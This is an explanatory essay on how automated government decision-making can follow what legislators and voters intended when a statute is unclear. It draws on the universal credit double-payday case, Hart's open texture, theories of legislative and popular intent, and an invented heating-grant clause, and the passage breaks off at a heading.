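# How automated government decisions can follow what legislators and voters intended when the law is unclear

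## How an enacted text becomes an automated decision, and the ways it can be unclear

Automated decision-making in government is the use of computer programs to apply laws to individual people, for example to calculate a benefit, assess a tax, issue a fine or refuse a permit. The authority is the public body that runs the program and answers for the results. The program's rules come from a text that other people, either legislators or voters in a ballot measure, voted into law. Those people are the text's enactors.

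Enacted texts are often underspecified, meaning that even a careful reader who considers the whole statute and its context can't tell how the text applies to some case. An official who runs into this problem can ask a colleague, delay the decision, or decide one case and reconsider at the next. A program can do these things only if someone builds them in. An ordinary program returns the same answer for everyone whose inputs match, so whoever writes it has to choose in advance, for thousands of people at once, which reading of the text applies. A reading is a meaning the text can reasonably bear. Ideally, the programmer would choose the reading the enactors intended, but that is often hard to find out, and sometimes they may not have intended any particular reading.

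### A heating grant with two readings

Take an invented clause from an invented statute:

> A household whose income in a month is below £1,500 and that includes a dependent child shall receive £200 for that month.

This seems easy to automate because a programmer could write it in one line: if income is below 1,500 and the number of dependent children is at least one, pay 200.

Suppose a mother earns £1,100 a month. Her employer pays each month's wages on the first of that month, but 1 April is a bank holiday, so April's wages reach her account on 31 March. Her job hasn't changed, but how much she gets from the grant depends on what "income in a month" means.

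| Reading of "income in a month" | March | April | Grant over both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money received in the month | £2,200, so no grant | £0, so £200 | £200 |
| Money earned for the month | £1,100, so £200 | £1,100, so £200 | £400 |

Both readings fit the ordinary meaning of the words. Money received is easier to compute, because every bank statement and payroll record has a payment date. Money earned fits better with the idea that she is just as poor in March as in February, but someone has to find out which month each payment belongs to. The one-line program doesn't show which reading was chosen. It has a variable called "income", whose meaning is set when somebody connects it to a column in a database.

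### From statute to software

Universal credit, a British means-tested benefit, produced nearly the same problem for real people. The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) describes Danielle Johnson, a dinner lady who earned £472 a month. Her employer paid her on the last working day of each month. Because of the date she had applied, her benefit was assessed over monthly periods that began on the last day of each month. Whenever that day fell on a weekend, she was paid before the new period began, so the previous period contained two payments. Her award fell for that period, then rose for the next, when she appeared to have no pay.

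The swings did not cancel out, because claimants with children may earn a certain amount, the work allowance, before the benefit starts to shrink, and they cannot use that allowance in a period without pay. At the rates in the judgment (an allowance of £292, then 63p off the award for each pound earned above it), a double payday would cost someone on her wage about £184.

Several people contributed to that result. In the Welfare Reform Act 2012, Parliament required the authority to deduct "an amount in respect of earned income calculated in the prescribed manner", but left ministers to prescribe the manner. The Act allowed them to average a person's income over a period, which would have smoothed out the early paydays, but they did not use that power. Their 2013 regulations instead based earned income on "the actual amounts received in that period", and tied those amounts to a data feed of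 what employers report to the tax authority, which passes it to the benefits department. If no report arrives, the income normally counts as nil. In this case, the department believed that the regulations already contained the reading that suits a computer before any programmer worked on them.

Guidance, the department's instructions to its own staff, ranks below regulations and can settle questions that both statute and regulations leave open. For example, universal credit claimants must accept a written list of commitments within a period that the regulations let the minister set. Guidance sets it at seven days, with extensions for people in difficulty, according to *You reap what you code* (2023), a Child Poverty Action Group study that compares the law with the guidance, the software and what happens to claimants. In 2022 the department refused 6% of claims because the claimant had not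 accepted the commitments.

The last step is what the software shows officials on screen. The same study describes a task that tells them to close a claim, giving "failed to attend initial interview" as the reason, although missing an interview is not by itself a legal ground for refusal. In 2019, about 11% of claims failed because the claimant had not booked or had not attended an interview. The group campaigns for claimants and instructed lawyers for three of the women in the Johnson case, so it reads the law as a litigant would, but the percentages come from the department's replies to freedom-of-information requests.

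When Johnson and the others went to court, the judges disagreed about what the regulation meant. The Divisional Court held that officials had to make an adjustment when pay received in one period belonged to another. The minister appealed, arguing that automated awards for millions of people need clear inputs, and that the scheme could not achieve what Parliament intended if officials had to work out which pay related to which period. The claimants also relied on the law's purpose, saying that such an arbitrary result went against the aims of the reform. The Court of Appeal agreed with the minister about the wording, as Hall explains in *UC and 'double payment' of wages*, but it found her failure to provide any other way of calculating these claimants' earnings irrational and therefore unlawful.

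Johnson's problem was visible in a published regulation, but many choices are not. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, studied two Dutch agencies and concluded that the discretion once held by officials at the counter had passed to system designers, legal staff and IT experts. These people decide which definitions to use and what vague terms will mean, and their decisions bind every later case. In one of the Dutch examples, the designers turned the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, and the administrative court later rejected their interpretation.

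### Three kinds of automation

The Dutch systems ran on hand-written rules, the oldest kind of automation and still the easiest to inspect. Lawyers and programmers write out conditions and results, and the computer applies them. Bovens and Zouridis note that this suits laws with an if/then structure much better than laws that list interests for an official to weigh. They describe how Dutch officials who awarded student grants once guessed the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts, and gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. By the early 1980s the officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal, and in 1986 a new and very detailed Student Finance Act removed them from ordinary cases. The law had changed to suit automation, as it did for Dutch speeding fines in 1990. Until then a prosecutor could reduce a fine if the driver showed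 that a traffic sign was missing, but afterwards the fine was the same whatever the circumstances.

Statistical scoring instead compares a new case with a large store of old ones and produces a number, such as the probability that a claim contains an error. The authority picks a cut-off above which it inspects, delays or refuses a claim. Nobody writes down what counts as income. The human choices lie in the old records, the outcome the designers want to predict and the cut-off. If officials had always treated the heating grant's "income" as money received, a score trained on their decisions would continue that reading, but a judge could not find it in any line of code.

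A language model is an AI system trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language. An authority can give it the clause and the applicant's file and ask whether she qualifies. Nobody has to define the terms beforehand, so the model may settle their meaning anew each time, influenced by its training data and the wording of the question. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) worry that a model returns one meaning where several were legitimate. Their paper, *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, mentions an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts". In 2023 the district used ChatGPT to check its catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand.

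An authority can combine the three. For example, a language model might extract dates and amounts from uploaded payslips, a hand-written rule might compute the grant, and a score might determine which awards an official checks.

### What can be unclear about one clause

The heating grant has more than one thing wrong with it, and the faults need different cures.

"Income in a month" is ambiguous because it has two distinct meanings, and the reader has to choose between them. "Dependent child" is mostly vague, meaning that it has one meaning with borderline cases. People may agree roughly on what dependence is and still disagree about whether it covers a 19-year-old student who lives at home, has a Saturday job and eats her parents' food. A programmer can resolve an ambiguous term by picking from a short list of meanings, but a vague term requires her to draw a line somewhere along a range,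 such as under 18, or under 20 and in full-time education. Any line will put some very similar people on opposite sides. Gur-Arieh and her co-authors note that one term can be both ambiguous and vague. "Child" can mean a minor or somebody's offspring of any age, and the question of whether the student is dependent arises only if the second meaning is chosen.

A gap is a case the text does not provide for. For example, a boy's parents separate, he spends alternate weeks with each of them, and both households have low incomes. The clause does not specify whether both households get £200, only the first to apply gets it, or they share it. A strict reader might argue that there is no gap, because each household "includes" the boy and each shall therefore receive the money. This argument is fair, so people can disagree about whether a text has a gap before they disagree about how to fill it.

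A conflict arises when a second provision contradicts the first. Suppose an older statute bars every household with savings above £16,000 from all income-related support. The grant clause requires payment to a family with £1,100 a month in wages and £20,000 in the bank, but the older statute forbids it. Each provision is clear on its own, but the program still has to rank them. If two teams encode the statutes separately, the ranking may depend accidentally on which check runs last.

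Sometimes the enactors leave a term open on purpose and name who is to define it. The 2012 Act's "prescribed manner" is an example of this deliberate delegation. If the grant clause had referred to "income, as the minister may define it in regulations", nobody would need to guess what the legislature thought about early paydays, because it would have left that question to the minister. A programmer would need to check whether the minister had answered it, and would have no authority to answer it if the minister had not yet done so.

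Doubts about facts can look like doubts about meaning, especially on a screen. One universal credit claimant told the Child Poverty Action Group that the department had counted £2,555 of income she had never received. She needed someone to check a bank statement, not interpret the word "income". More evidence resolves a factual doubt, but the mother with the early payday could produce all her payslips and still not know whether she is due £200 or £400.

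Bad writing can also mislead readers when the law does have a definite answer. Nilsson and Nistotskaya (2025), in *Legal Clarity and Impartiality*, gave 885 current and former government officials an invented zoning law and an application to build an attic flat, and asked them to choose the one correct decision from four. Half saw the law in plain language. The others saw the same requirements in traditional legal style, with passives, nested clauses, a Latin phrase and some loosely worded passages. About 60% of the officials with the plain version chose correctly (265 of 445), compared with 49% of those with the legalistic version (215 of 440). The second group's wrong answers were also more spread out. The participants answered online in about five and a half minutes, without colleagues or a legal department, so real offices may do better. Still, about four in ten chose wrongly even with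 the plain version. Software would at least treat all applicants alike, but if its programmer misread the law, it would repeat the mistake for all of them.

### Open texture and the vehicle in the park

Better drafting would help with much of this, and would probably have covered the early payday. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard argument that drafting can never cover every case.

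Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly bans cars, but it is unclear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart held that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or people could not use it to communicate, and that around this core lies a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Logic cannot settle these cases, because deduction can begin only after somebody has decided whether roller skates are vehicles for the purpose of this rule, and the features of the skates don't determine the answer. In Hart's words, "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". When software applies the rule, whoever set up the categories makes that decision, perhaps years before a case arises.

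Hart's book *The Concept of Law* (1961) calls this feature of rules open texture. The term covers words that may become unclear later as well as those that are vague now. "Payday", for example, may give no trouble for decades and then become doubtful when employers let staff draw their wages daily through an app. Hart's chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* traces the problem to two handicaps of every rule-maker. The first is ignorance of fact, because nobody can foresee every combination of circumstances. The second, which follows from the first, is indeterminacy of aim. The people who banned vehicles from the park had cars and buses in mind, and they decided that quiet mattered more than letting those in. They never considered a child's electric toy car, so they had no aim on whether quiet mattered more than the child's pleasure. Whoever decides that case later makes the aim more definite.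 Interpretive rules of thumb, which lawyers call canons, reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it, because they too consist of general words that need interpreting.

This matters for anyone who hopes to program what the enactors intended. If the members who voted for the heating grant all pictured a worker whose pay arrives on the same day each month, there may be no fact about their thinking that decides the case of the mother paid on 31 March. But Hart's example does not rule out that their broader purpose, helping poor families with fuel bills, decides it.

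In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Lon Fuller (1958) took Hart to mean that the ordinary meaning of single words fixes the core of a rule, and disputed this. Schauer (2008) retells Fuller's counterexample, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is hard to believe that the rule was meant to keep out a monument, and if it wasn't, even the clear cases depend on purpose. The same problem arises with the heating grant when a low-paid family with a small child rents a flat with heating included. The family fits every word of the clause but never sees a fuel bill. For automation, this is in one respect worse than the penumbra. A designer who lists possible vehicles will at least wonder about roller skates, but the family with heating included fills in the form like everyone else, and nothing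 in the data marks their case as unusual.

### Why legislatures leave texts open

Much of the openness in statutes is unintended and comes from limited foresight, but some is deliberate. Hart describes legislatures that expect cases to differ in ways they cannot predict. They require only a "fair rate" or "safe systems" of work from an industry, and leave a specialist body to turn these phrases into detailed rules, sometimes after an inquiry with arguments from both sides. These legislatures trust later experts to know more than they do.

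Legislators may also leave a term unclear so that they can reach a compromise. If one party wants the heating grant for families with low wages and another wants it for families with no cash in hand this month, neither may have a majority, but both can vote for a grant based on "income". Gur-Arieh and her co-authors give similar examples from outside legislatures, including diplomats who draft open clauses so that states with divergent interests can sign. They also cite Diane Coyle and Adrian Weller's argument that using machine learning in public policy requires objectives to be made explicit, which removes the flexibility that kept a consensus together. A programmer who connects "income" to the payment-date column gives one party the rule it lacked the votes to pass, most likely without knowing that the parties had disagreed.

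Some openness in the law is desirable. Hart thought that a rule detailed enough to settle every case in advance would be a bad ideal even if someone could write it, because it would decide questions "in the dark", before anyone had seen what was at stake. The duty to take reasonable care works because nobody tried to list every precaution a driver might need. But openness can also harm particular people. The Dutch girl who could sew lost money because of an official's discretion, and the detailed rules that replaced that discretion did not take her sewing into account. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them. Hart thought that every legal system compromises between rules that people can safely apply to themselves and questions that officials settle later, when a case has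 come up.

Software can keep some questions open in the same way, by stopping and referring the case to a person who can settle it. The universal credit problem was more or less resolved like this. The government changed the regulations from 16 November 2020 to let it move one of two monthly wages into a different assessment period, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Memo ADM 27/20* (2020). At first claimants had to spot the double payday and ask for the change. The department planned to automate the correction fully, the Child Poverty Action Group reports, but found that in 25% of cases the answer was not straightforward. Since August 2021 the system has flagged likely cases and a case manager acts on them. Most of those affected now seem to get the right amount. In one case that the group took up, though, the system raised no flag because the claimant had had double paydays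 before and the software no longer treated one as unusual.

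## What it means for a legislature to intend something

In the universal credit case, the minister and the claimants both said Parliament's intention supported them. Both could be right, because lawyers use "intention" to mean several different things, and evidence of one can be useless for establishing another. An authority that wants its software to follow the enactors' intention has to know which of these it is looking for. It also has to deal with the old objection that a legislature doesn't intend anything, because it is a crowd of people.

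### Four things called intent

In *Legislative Intent* (1966), the philosopher Gerald Mac Callum argued that much of the confusion about intent comes from treating separate questions as one. Even for an imagined legislature with a single member, he found seven things someone might mean by asking what the legislator intended, from whether he signed the right document to what he hoped the law would do for his career. Judges rarely consider career hopes, but four senses of intent matter for automation.

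The intended meaning is how the enactors expected readers to understand the words. If the members who voted for the heating grant knew "income in a month" from a tax form, where it meant money received, they intended that meaning, whatever they hoped the grant would achieve. The intended result is what they wanted to happen in a particular case, for example that the mother whose April wages arrive on 31 March should get £400 over the two months. The purpose is the change they wanted the law to make, such as helping poor families with fuel bills. The hypothetical decision is what they would have chosen if somebody had described early paydays to them before the vote.

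These can conflict. Mac Callum notes that a law can disappoint its author in two ways. People may not understand the words as he expected, or they may understand them perfectly and the law may still not do what he hoped. Officials who always read a law in whatever way achieves its purpose assume that legislators never choose a poor means, and they may give the words a meaning that nobody who voted for them expected. The hypothetical decision can also differ from the purpose. A member who wanted to help poor families might still have refused the mother her extra £200 on learning that the authority would need hundreds of new staff to match wages to months.

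### The case against a collective intention

The sceptical argument has four steps:

1. Only minds have intentions.
2. A legislature consists of many minds and has no mind of its own.
3. In the cases that cause trouble, the members disagreed or never considered the question.
4. No neutral procedure combines their separate views into one.

It follows that a legislature has no intention about those cases. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, finds versions of this argument in schools of American legal thought that otherwise agree on very little. Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, for example, taught judges to look for a statute's purpose, yet they thought it overwhelmingly probable that in a hard case the legislature had given the matter no thought and had no intent about it. (Henry Hart is not the H. L. A. Hart of the vehicle in the park.)

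The philosopher Jeremy Waldron's main objection to the idea of a legislative intention, which he made in 1999, is that a legislature comprises many people whose states of mind vary radically. Mac Callum had already answered the crudest form of this claim. He argued that two men rolling a log towards a river to float it downstream share at least one intention, even though they have separate minds. He also pointed out that nobody calls it a fiction that a legislature "enacted a sales tax", since legal rules determine which actions by members count as an act of the legislature. But no similar rules determine what counts as the legislature's intention, beyond the intention to enact the text.

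The claim that members disagreed or never considered the question goes back to Max Radin, who argued in 1930 that the chance of several hundred legislators all having the same particular situation in mind was infinitesimally small. Even if they did, he added, a later reader couldn't find out, because most of them only voted yes, and people do that for hundreds of reasons. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle made a similar point in *Congress is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992). *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (Doerfler, 2017) gives the example of one legislator who supports a policy because she thinks it will work, and another who supports it because he thinks it won't but wants to look as if he is doing something.

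Radin's argument proves less than it seems to. Mac Callum imagines sending an assistant to collect every ashtray in a building that neither of them knows. The assistant returns with none, explaining that his employer never thought of any particular ashtray and so can't have intended him to take it. The excuse fails because people routinely intend things about cases they have not pictured. But if the assistant had torn ashtrays off the walls, his employer could fairly object that he never meant him to do that. Mac Callum argues that legislators' failure to think of a case matters only if they would have made an exception for it, which someone who knows them well enough can sometimes tell. Some objects are so unlike ordinary ashtrays that the employer himself would hesitate over whether to include them. He did intend something, but his intention is too imprecise to settle these cases.

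Mac Callum also caught one sceptic moving from saying that legislators do not always agree about a word to saying that they never do. The difference matters a great deal for automation. Justice Antonin Scalia, a leading sceptic on the US Supreme Court, said that 99.99% of the interpretive questions that reach the courts have no legislative intent behind them, but people seldom litigate the easy questions. Most applicants for the heating grant would have a seven-year-old who lives at home and wages that arrive on the usual day. It's hard to believe that the members who voted for the grant had no common intention about these applicants.

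### Why adding up the members' views can fail

For the remaining cases, someone has to combine what different members thought. In 1986, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked whose thoughts should count. A court might count everyone in the chamber, including the opponents, or mainly the members who spoke most, or also the officials who wrote the first draft and the president who signed the bill. If a court settled this and had a complete table of everyone's opinions, it could adopt the view of any group large enough to have passed the bill alone, the most common view, or the view of an imaginary average member. In Manning's account, Dworkin's point is that the table doesn't determine which method to use.

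Majority voting does not remove the difficulty of saying what a legislature intends. Suppose three members, A, B and C, must decide whether the heating grant counts wages when received, when earned, or as an average over several months. A ranks the options in that order. B prefers earned, then averaged, then received. C prefers averaged, then received, then earned. Received beats earned by two votes to one, earned beats averaged, and averaged beats received. If the chamber votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the "will of the majority" depends on who sets the order. Shepsle and others based much of their scepticism about legislative intent on such cycles. Daniel Farber and Philip Frickey reply, as Doerfler reports, that real legislatures are much more stable than this theory predicts.

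A different problem arises even when nobody manipulates the order of votes. Suppose a low-income household's only child is a 19-year-old student who lives away from home during term. The household's grant depends on whether she is a dependent child and whether she belongs to the household. The three members never voted on either question, but imagine an exceptionally good archive recorded what each of them thought.

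| Member | Is a 19-year-old student a dependent child? | Does a child who lives away in term belong to the household? | Should this household get the grant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent. A majority says yes to each question, and two yeses entitle the household to the money, yet only A would pay it. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this pattern in courts with several judges. The judges may decide every legal point by majority and then, also by majority, reject the result that follows. Christian List and Philip Pettit generalised the pattern, now called the discursive dilemma, beyond courts. In 2002 they proved that, for questions linked in this way, no procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual views, treat all members alike, decide every question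 by the same rule, and guarantee a complete and consistent set of group answers.

A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of these conditions. It can vote only on the separate questions and accept whatever follows from them, in which case it pays the grant, or vote only on the result, in which case it refuses. It could also let one member decide everything. The members' opinions don't favour any of these options over the others.

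Programmers tend to make the choice by accident. They usually break a rule into parts, so one of them might define "dependent child" and another "household", each checking the archive for what most members thought. Both definitions would match the majority's view, but the program would pay a grant that two of the three members opposed. If the authority instead asked what most members wanted for students living away from home, its program would not pay the grant. A tester who compared either program with the archive could report that it followed the majority.

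### A plan that members vote for

Richard Ekins, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts that adding up individual legislators' intentions is hopeless, but concludes that sceptics are wrong to look for legislative intent there. His book *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012) treats the legislature as a group that acts on a plan. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts this with Waldron's "voting machine" model, in which a statute is the output of a process and no agent chooses it.

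Ekins builds on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together. Law & Liberty's *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?* explains that members of a group have a joint intention when they intend the same plan and the smaller plans that fit within it, and each intends this partly because the others do. The members of a legislature share a standing intention to make law by a certain procedure, and that intention persists as individuals join and leave. The bill before them is the plan they then adopt. In Manning's summary of Ekins, the legislature intends the scheme that the bill sets out for the community, and readers may expect that scheme to be as coherent as if one person had chosen it.

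On this account, the views of the three members in the table are irrelevant. An interpreter would study the rest of the statute, and might find a clause that ends the grant when a child "sets up home elsewhere". A room in a student hall is probably not a home in that sense, so she still seems to count as part of the household under the scheme.

Manning objects that Ekins describes an ideal legislature. Ekins concedes that the US Congress struggles to legislate well because so many people can block a bill or demand changes to it, but he still wants readers to presume that its statutes are coherent. Manning says Ekins never explains why they should. This seems a serious problem for deliberate compromises. If one party voted for "income" hoping it meant low wages and another hoping it meant no cash in hand, the bill contains no common plan on that point, and an interpreter who presumes there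 is one will give a party something it did not win in the vote.

### Committees and drafters

Few legislators write the bills they vote on, so perhaps the legislature's intention is the intention of the people it trusts with the details. Judge Learned Hand took this view in 1935. He wrote that members decide the general purposes and accept the work of committees on the rest "because legislation could not go on in any other way".

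Mac Callum thought this model fitted what judges do better than any other and was also the hardest to justify. To show that a committee speaks for the legislature, one must first show that the legislature intended it to, which brings back the original question. A business agent can usually bind his principal directly, whereas a committee's draft has no legal effect until the legislature passes it. Doerfler argues that when a company's chief lawyer decides to settle a lawsuit, the company intends to settle, even if most of its staff have never heard of the case, because they share an intention to leave legal strategy to her. He argues that members of Congress share no such intention to treat a bill's sponsors as authoritative, and have no way of reconciling what a committee meant with what a later amendment's author meant.

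However, Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staff who help draft bills and found that the staff considered committee reports at least as important as the statutory text in shaping how legislators understand a bill. Manning accepts the finding but denies that it settles anything, since the same legislators choose to vote on the text and not on the report.

In *Legislative Intent*, McNollgast (1994) compare legislators who haven't read a statute to clients, who often sign a contract after barely glancing at what their lawyers negotiated. (McNollgast is the joint pen name of Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, who study politics and economics.) Nobody concludes that such a contract fails to express the clients' agreement. The comparison helps explain how a statute can express the will of members who never read it. It gives less support to the use of committee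 reports, because clients sign the contract, not their lawyers' notes.

### The members whose votes were needed

McNollgast also propose a more selective search. They treat a statute as a bargain and ask who had to be satisfied for it to pass. In the United States, these people include the members whose votes made up the majority, the committee chairs and party leaders who could have stopped the bill, and usually the president, who could have vetoed it. McNollgast give no weight to the wishes of members who opposed the bill at the key votes, even if those members supported it at the end. A defeated amendment is still useful evidence of what the winning side did not want.

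This narrows the table of three members, with awkward results. If only A and B voted for the heating grant, the supporters agree that the student is a dependent child but split on whether she belongs to the household. If only A and C voted for it, they agree that she belongs to the household but split on whether she is a dependent child. If B and C passed it over A's opposition, both would refuse the grant, each for a reason the other rejects. A program could follow B and C on this household, but it would have no agreed rule to apply to the next one. McNollgast would answer that one should look for the deal the supporters struck instead of adding up their opinions, which is a fair answer where the record contains a deal.

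McNollgast's main contribution is a test of which statements to believe. A statement is informative if the speaker had to give something up to make it, or if colleagues could punish him for lying. The floor manager, who steers a bill through debate for the majority, answers members' questions about what it means. If he misleads them, he may lose his position and their trust on the next bill. Other speeches take little effort and carry little risk. McNollgast repeat the example of Representative Ken Hechler, who typed a speech in his office and inserted it into the official record of Congress. In it he admitted, "I am not really speaking these words".

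They illustrate the value of a good statement with some arithmetic. From the text alone, a judge gives one reading of a clause a 40% chance of being what the enactors intended and three other readings 20% each. She then finds that the floor manager endorsed one of the less likely readings, and she believes that floor managers are truthful nine times in ten. By Bayes' rule, the probability of that reading becomes

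(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69,

and the former favourite drops to about 15%. The formula assumes that a manager who misleads always does so in favour of this same reading. If he were equally likely to name any of the wrong ones, the answer would be about 87%. A computer can do this easily, but somebody has to supply the nine in ten, which is an invented figure. McNollgast also consider what happens if the House manager endorses one reading and the Senate manager another. The likeliest explanation is that both were honest and the supporters had a disagreement that none of them noticed. In that case there is no intention for a program to find, and it should refer the question to someone who can settle it.

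*Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus* (1972) shows how a judge can go wrong with this kind of material. The judge held that the Clean Air Act of 1970 obliged states to prevent significant deterioration of air that was still clean. His evidence included a 1969 guideline about an earlier Act, a statement by health department officials whom nobody could hold to account for it, and part of a Senate report passage that favoured keeping clean areas clean. According to McNollgast, he left out the rest of the passage, which allowed exceptions. All three documents cover the right subject in the right words, so a program that retrieves the passages most similar to a question could easily make the same mistakes.

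Someone still has to decide that the members who could block a bill count for more than those who merely voted for it. McNollgast defend this weighting as a description of how bargains work in Congress, and say they need no theory of how courts should behave. But an authority that builds their test into its software takes a position on Dworkin's question of whose thoughts should count.

### The intent of a reasonable reader

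Textualists hold that judges should follow what the enacted words mean to a reasonable reader. They avoid that question because they don't look for anyone's actual thoughts. Scalia said they look instead for "objectified" intent, which is the intent a reasonable person would gather from reading the text alongside the rest of the law.

Doerfler defends legislative intent as a useful fiction. Within a game of cops and robbers, it is true that Mary has a gun if she is holding a twig. Similarly, readers can pretend that a statute had a single author and ask what that author would have meant by its words. He thinks readers need this pretence to understand even simple sentences. The War Powers Resolution, an American statute, requires the president to stop using the armed forces within sixty days unless, among other things, Congress "has declared war". Everyone takes this to mean a declaration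 for the present fighting, since the point was to limit the president. A program that applied the words literally would count the 1941 declaration against Japan and never enforce the limit.

So objectified intent still requires a view of what the law was for, and Doerfler uses this to criticise textualists who rank evidence about word usage above evidence about policy. He also disagrees with people who interpret statutes by studying how Congress works. He argues that a law addresses citizens as well as legislators, and that the context that fixes its meaning is what both could be expected to know. If a court looks beyond the law itself, it has more reason to consult public speeches and news coverage than a committee report that few citizens have seen.

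This makes the evidence easier to collect, and it is fairer to people who must obey the law without access to the legislature's archives. But it may not match what any enactor had in mind, and it leaves some cases open. Two reasonable people could disagree about how "income in a month" applies to the mother's wages, as the judges in the universal credit case disagreed about "received in that period".

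### Which documents a program should use

The four replies would have a programmer, or a language model working from a collection of documents, search in different places.

| Reply | Evidence to look for | Evidence to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Ekins's shared plan | The whole bill, how its parts fit together, the public explanation of the scheme | Individual members' opinions |
| Delegation to committees and drafters | Committee reports, drafting instructions, a record of who wrote each amendment | Speeches by members with no part in the drafting |
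| McNollgast's needed votes | Key votes, defeated amendments, floor managers' answers, majority committee reports | Opponents' speeches, remarks added to the record later, statements a president issues on signing |
| Objectified intent | The text, related statutes, ordinary and trade usage, perhaps news coverage at the time | Materials that only insiders would know |

The choice can decide a case. Suppose that the drafter of the heating grant left a note saying that wages count in the month when people earn them, while the floor manager told a doubtful member, who then voted yes, that officials would use the date on the bank statement. A program that follows the drafter pays the mother £400 over the two months, and one that follows McNollgast pays £200. One that uses objectified intent sets both remarks aside and relies on the statute. If an authority gives a language model these papers without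 specifying which of them count, the model's answer will depend on a ranking that no one chose.

Manning concludes that no amount of research into legislatures can supply the ranking, because what should count as the legislature's decision depends on the proper roles of legislatures and courts. Mac Callum was more hopeful. He noted that if courts used the same materials predictably, legislators would learn to write and correct those materials with that use in mind, and talk of legislative intent would become more realistic. A legislature could also set formal limits on what counts as evidence of its intent. For the heating grant, it could name an explanatory note that officials must follow, so that members would know before voting that the note would decide cases. Officials would then have to interpret the note as well, a problem Mac Callum warned about for statements of intent in general.

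## What voters intend when they pass a ballot measure

When voters make law themselves, most of the records that a programmer might search for a legislature's intention don't exist. In about half of the American states, private citizens can use an initiative, which means they draft a law, collect signatures and put it to a public vote. (In a referendum, the text or question comes from the legislature.) No committee reports on an initiative, and nobody can amend it on its way to the vote. *Rejecting the Myth of Popular Sovereignty and Applying an Agency Model* (Staszewski, 2003) explains that every state with the procedure forbids sponsors to change the substance once they start collecting signatures, even if they spot a mistake. A voter who likes the heating grant but wants a definition of "income" can only vote yes or no.

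Frickey (1997), in *Interpretation on the Borderline*, thinks ballot measures are probably more likely to be ambiguous than laws passed by a legislature. In 2011, for example, 66% of those voting in Ohio approved Issue 3, which bars any law or rule from compelling anyone "to participate in a health care system". Its sponsors were targeting the federal requirement to buy health insurance, though even supporters conceded before the vote that a state cannot override it. But the words stayed in the state constitution, and Gilbert (2013), in *Interpreting Initiatives*, lists state policies they might affect, including child support, workers' compensation and school immunisation. A program that enrols children in school must still either require proof of vaccination or not.

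Few voters read the wording of a ballot measure closely. In one survey that Staszewski cites, fewer than 17% said they usually read the legal text. A study of ballot language in four states found that in each state, under a fifth of adults were likely to have enough education to understand it. These figures date from the 1980s and early 1990s, but they are consistent with ballots in Oregon and Colorado, which print only a measure's title. A yes or no vote may not even show whether a voter supports the policy. Gilbert mentions a survey on a Californian rent control measure in which three-quarters of voters cast a vote that didn't match their views on rent control.

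### What judges say they are looking for

Jane Schacter's *The pursuit of 'popular intent'* (1995) examines fifty-three decisions, published over ten years, in which state high courts interpreted laws that voters had passed by initiative. In the vast majority, the judges said their task was to find what the voters intended. They looked mostly in the sources voters use least, such as the text, related statutes, earlier judgments and canons of interpretation, and occasionally in the official pamphlet that some states send to voters. With one exception, they never mentioned news coverage or advertising, where voters get most of their information.

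Schacter doesn't think judges could fix this by reading the advertisements, because campaigners write them to win votes and rarely address the detailed points that end up in court. She concludes that popular intent is largely illusory and that courts should stop claiming to find it. Later studies mostly confirm her account of what judges say, according to Gilbert, although one review of cases about drug treatment initiatives suggests that she overstated how much popular intent matters to judges.

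Part of her case is the same sceptical argument about groups, applied to millions of voters instead of hundreds of legislators. Ballot measures add another difficulty, which simple arithmetic shows.

### A majority for the measure and for neither reading

Suppose the heating grant was an initiative and passed by 60% to 40%. Out of every 100 voters, 35 voted yes because they took "income in a month" to mean money earned for the month, and 25 voted yes because they took it to mean money received in the month. The 35 would rather have no grant than one that depends on payroll dates, which they think is too arbitrary. The 25 would rather have no grant than one based on when wages were earned, because they think matching wages to months would take more staff than the grant is worth. The remaining 40 don't want any grant.

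| Proposal put to the same 100 voters | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| The clause as written | 60 | 40 |
| A grant that counts money earned for the month | 35 | 65 |
| A grant that counts money received in the month | 25 | 75 |

The clause passed only because it left the question open, but the authority must answer that question to automate the clause. Whichever reading the programmer picks, the software will carry out a policy that most voters would have rejected. The authority can't refuse to pay, because the clause is law.

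This depends on voters' second choices. If 16 of the 25 would rather have a grant for money earned than no grant, that grant passes by 51 to 49, and the authority has a majority to follow. But the official result is 60 to 40 in both cases, so the vote count can't show which one the authority faces. Frickey, whom Gilbert quotes, said the only practical way to investigate voters' motives would be to invade the secrecy of the ballot, and that even this might give unclear answers.

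### The words and the pamphlet

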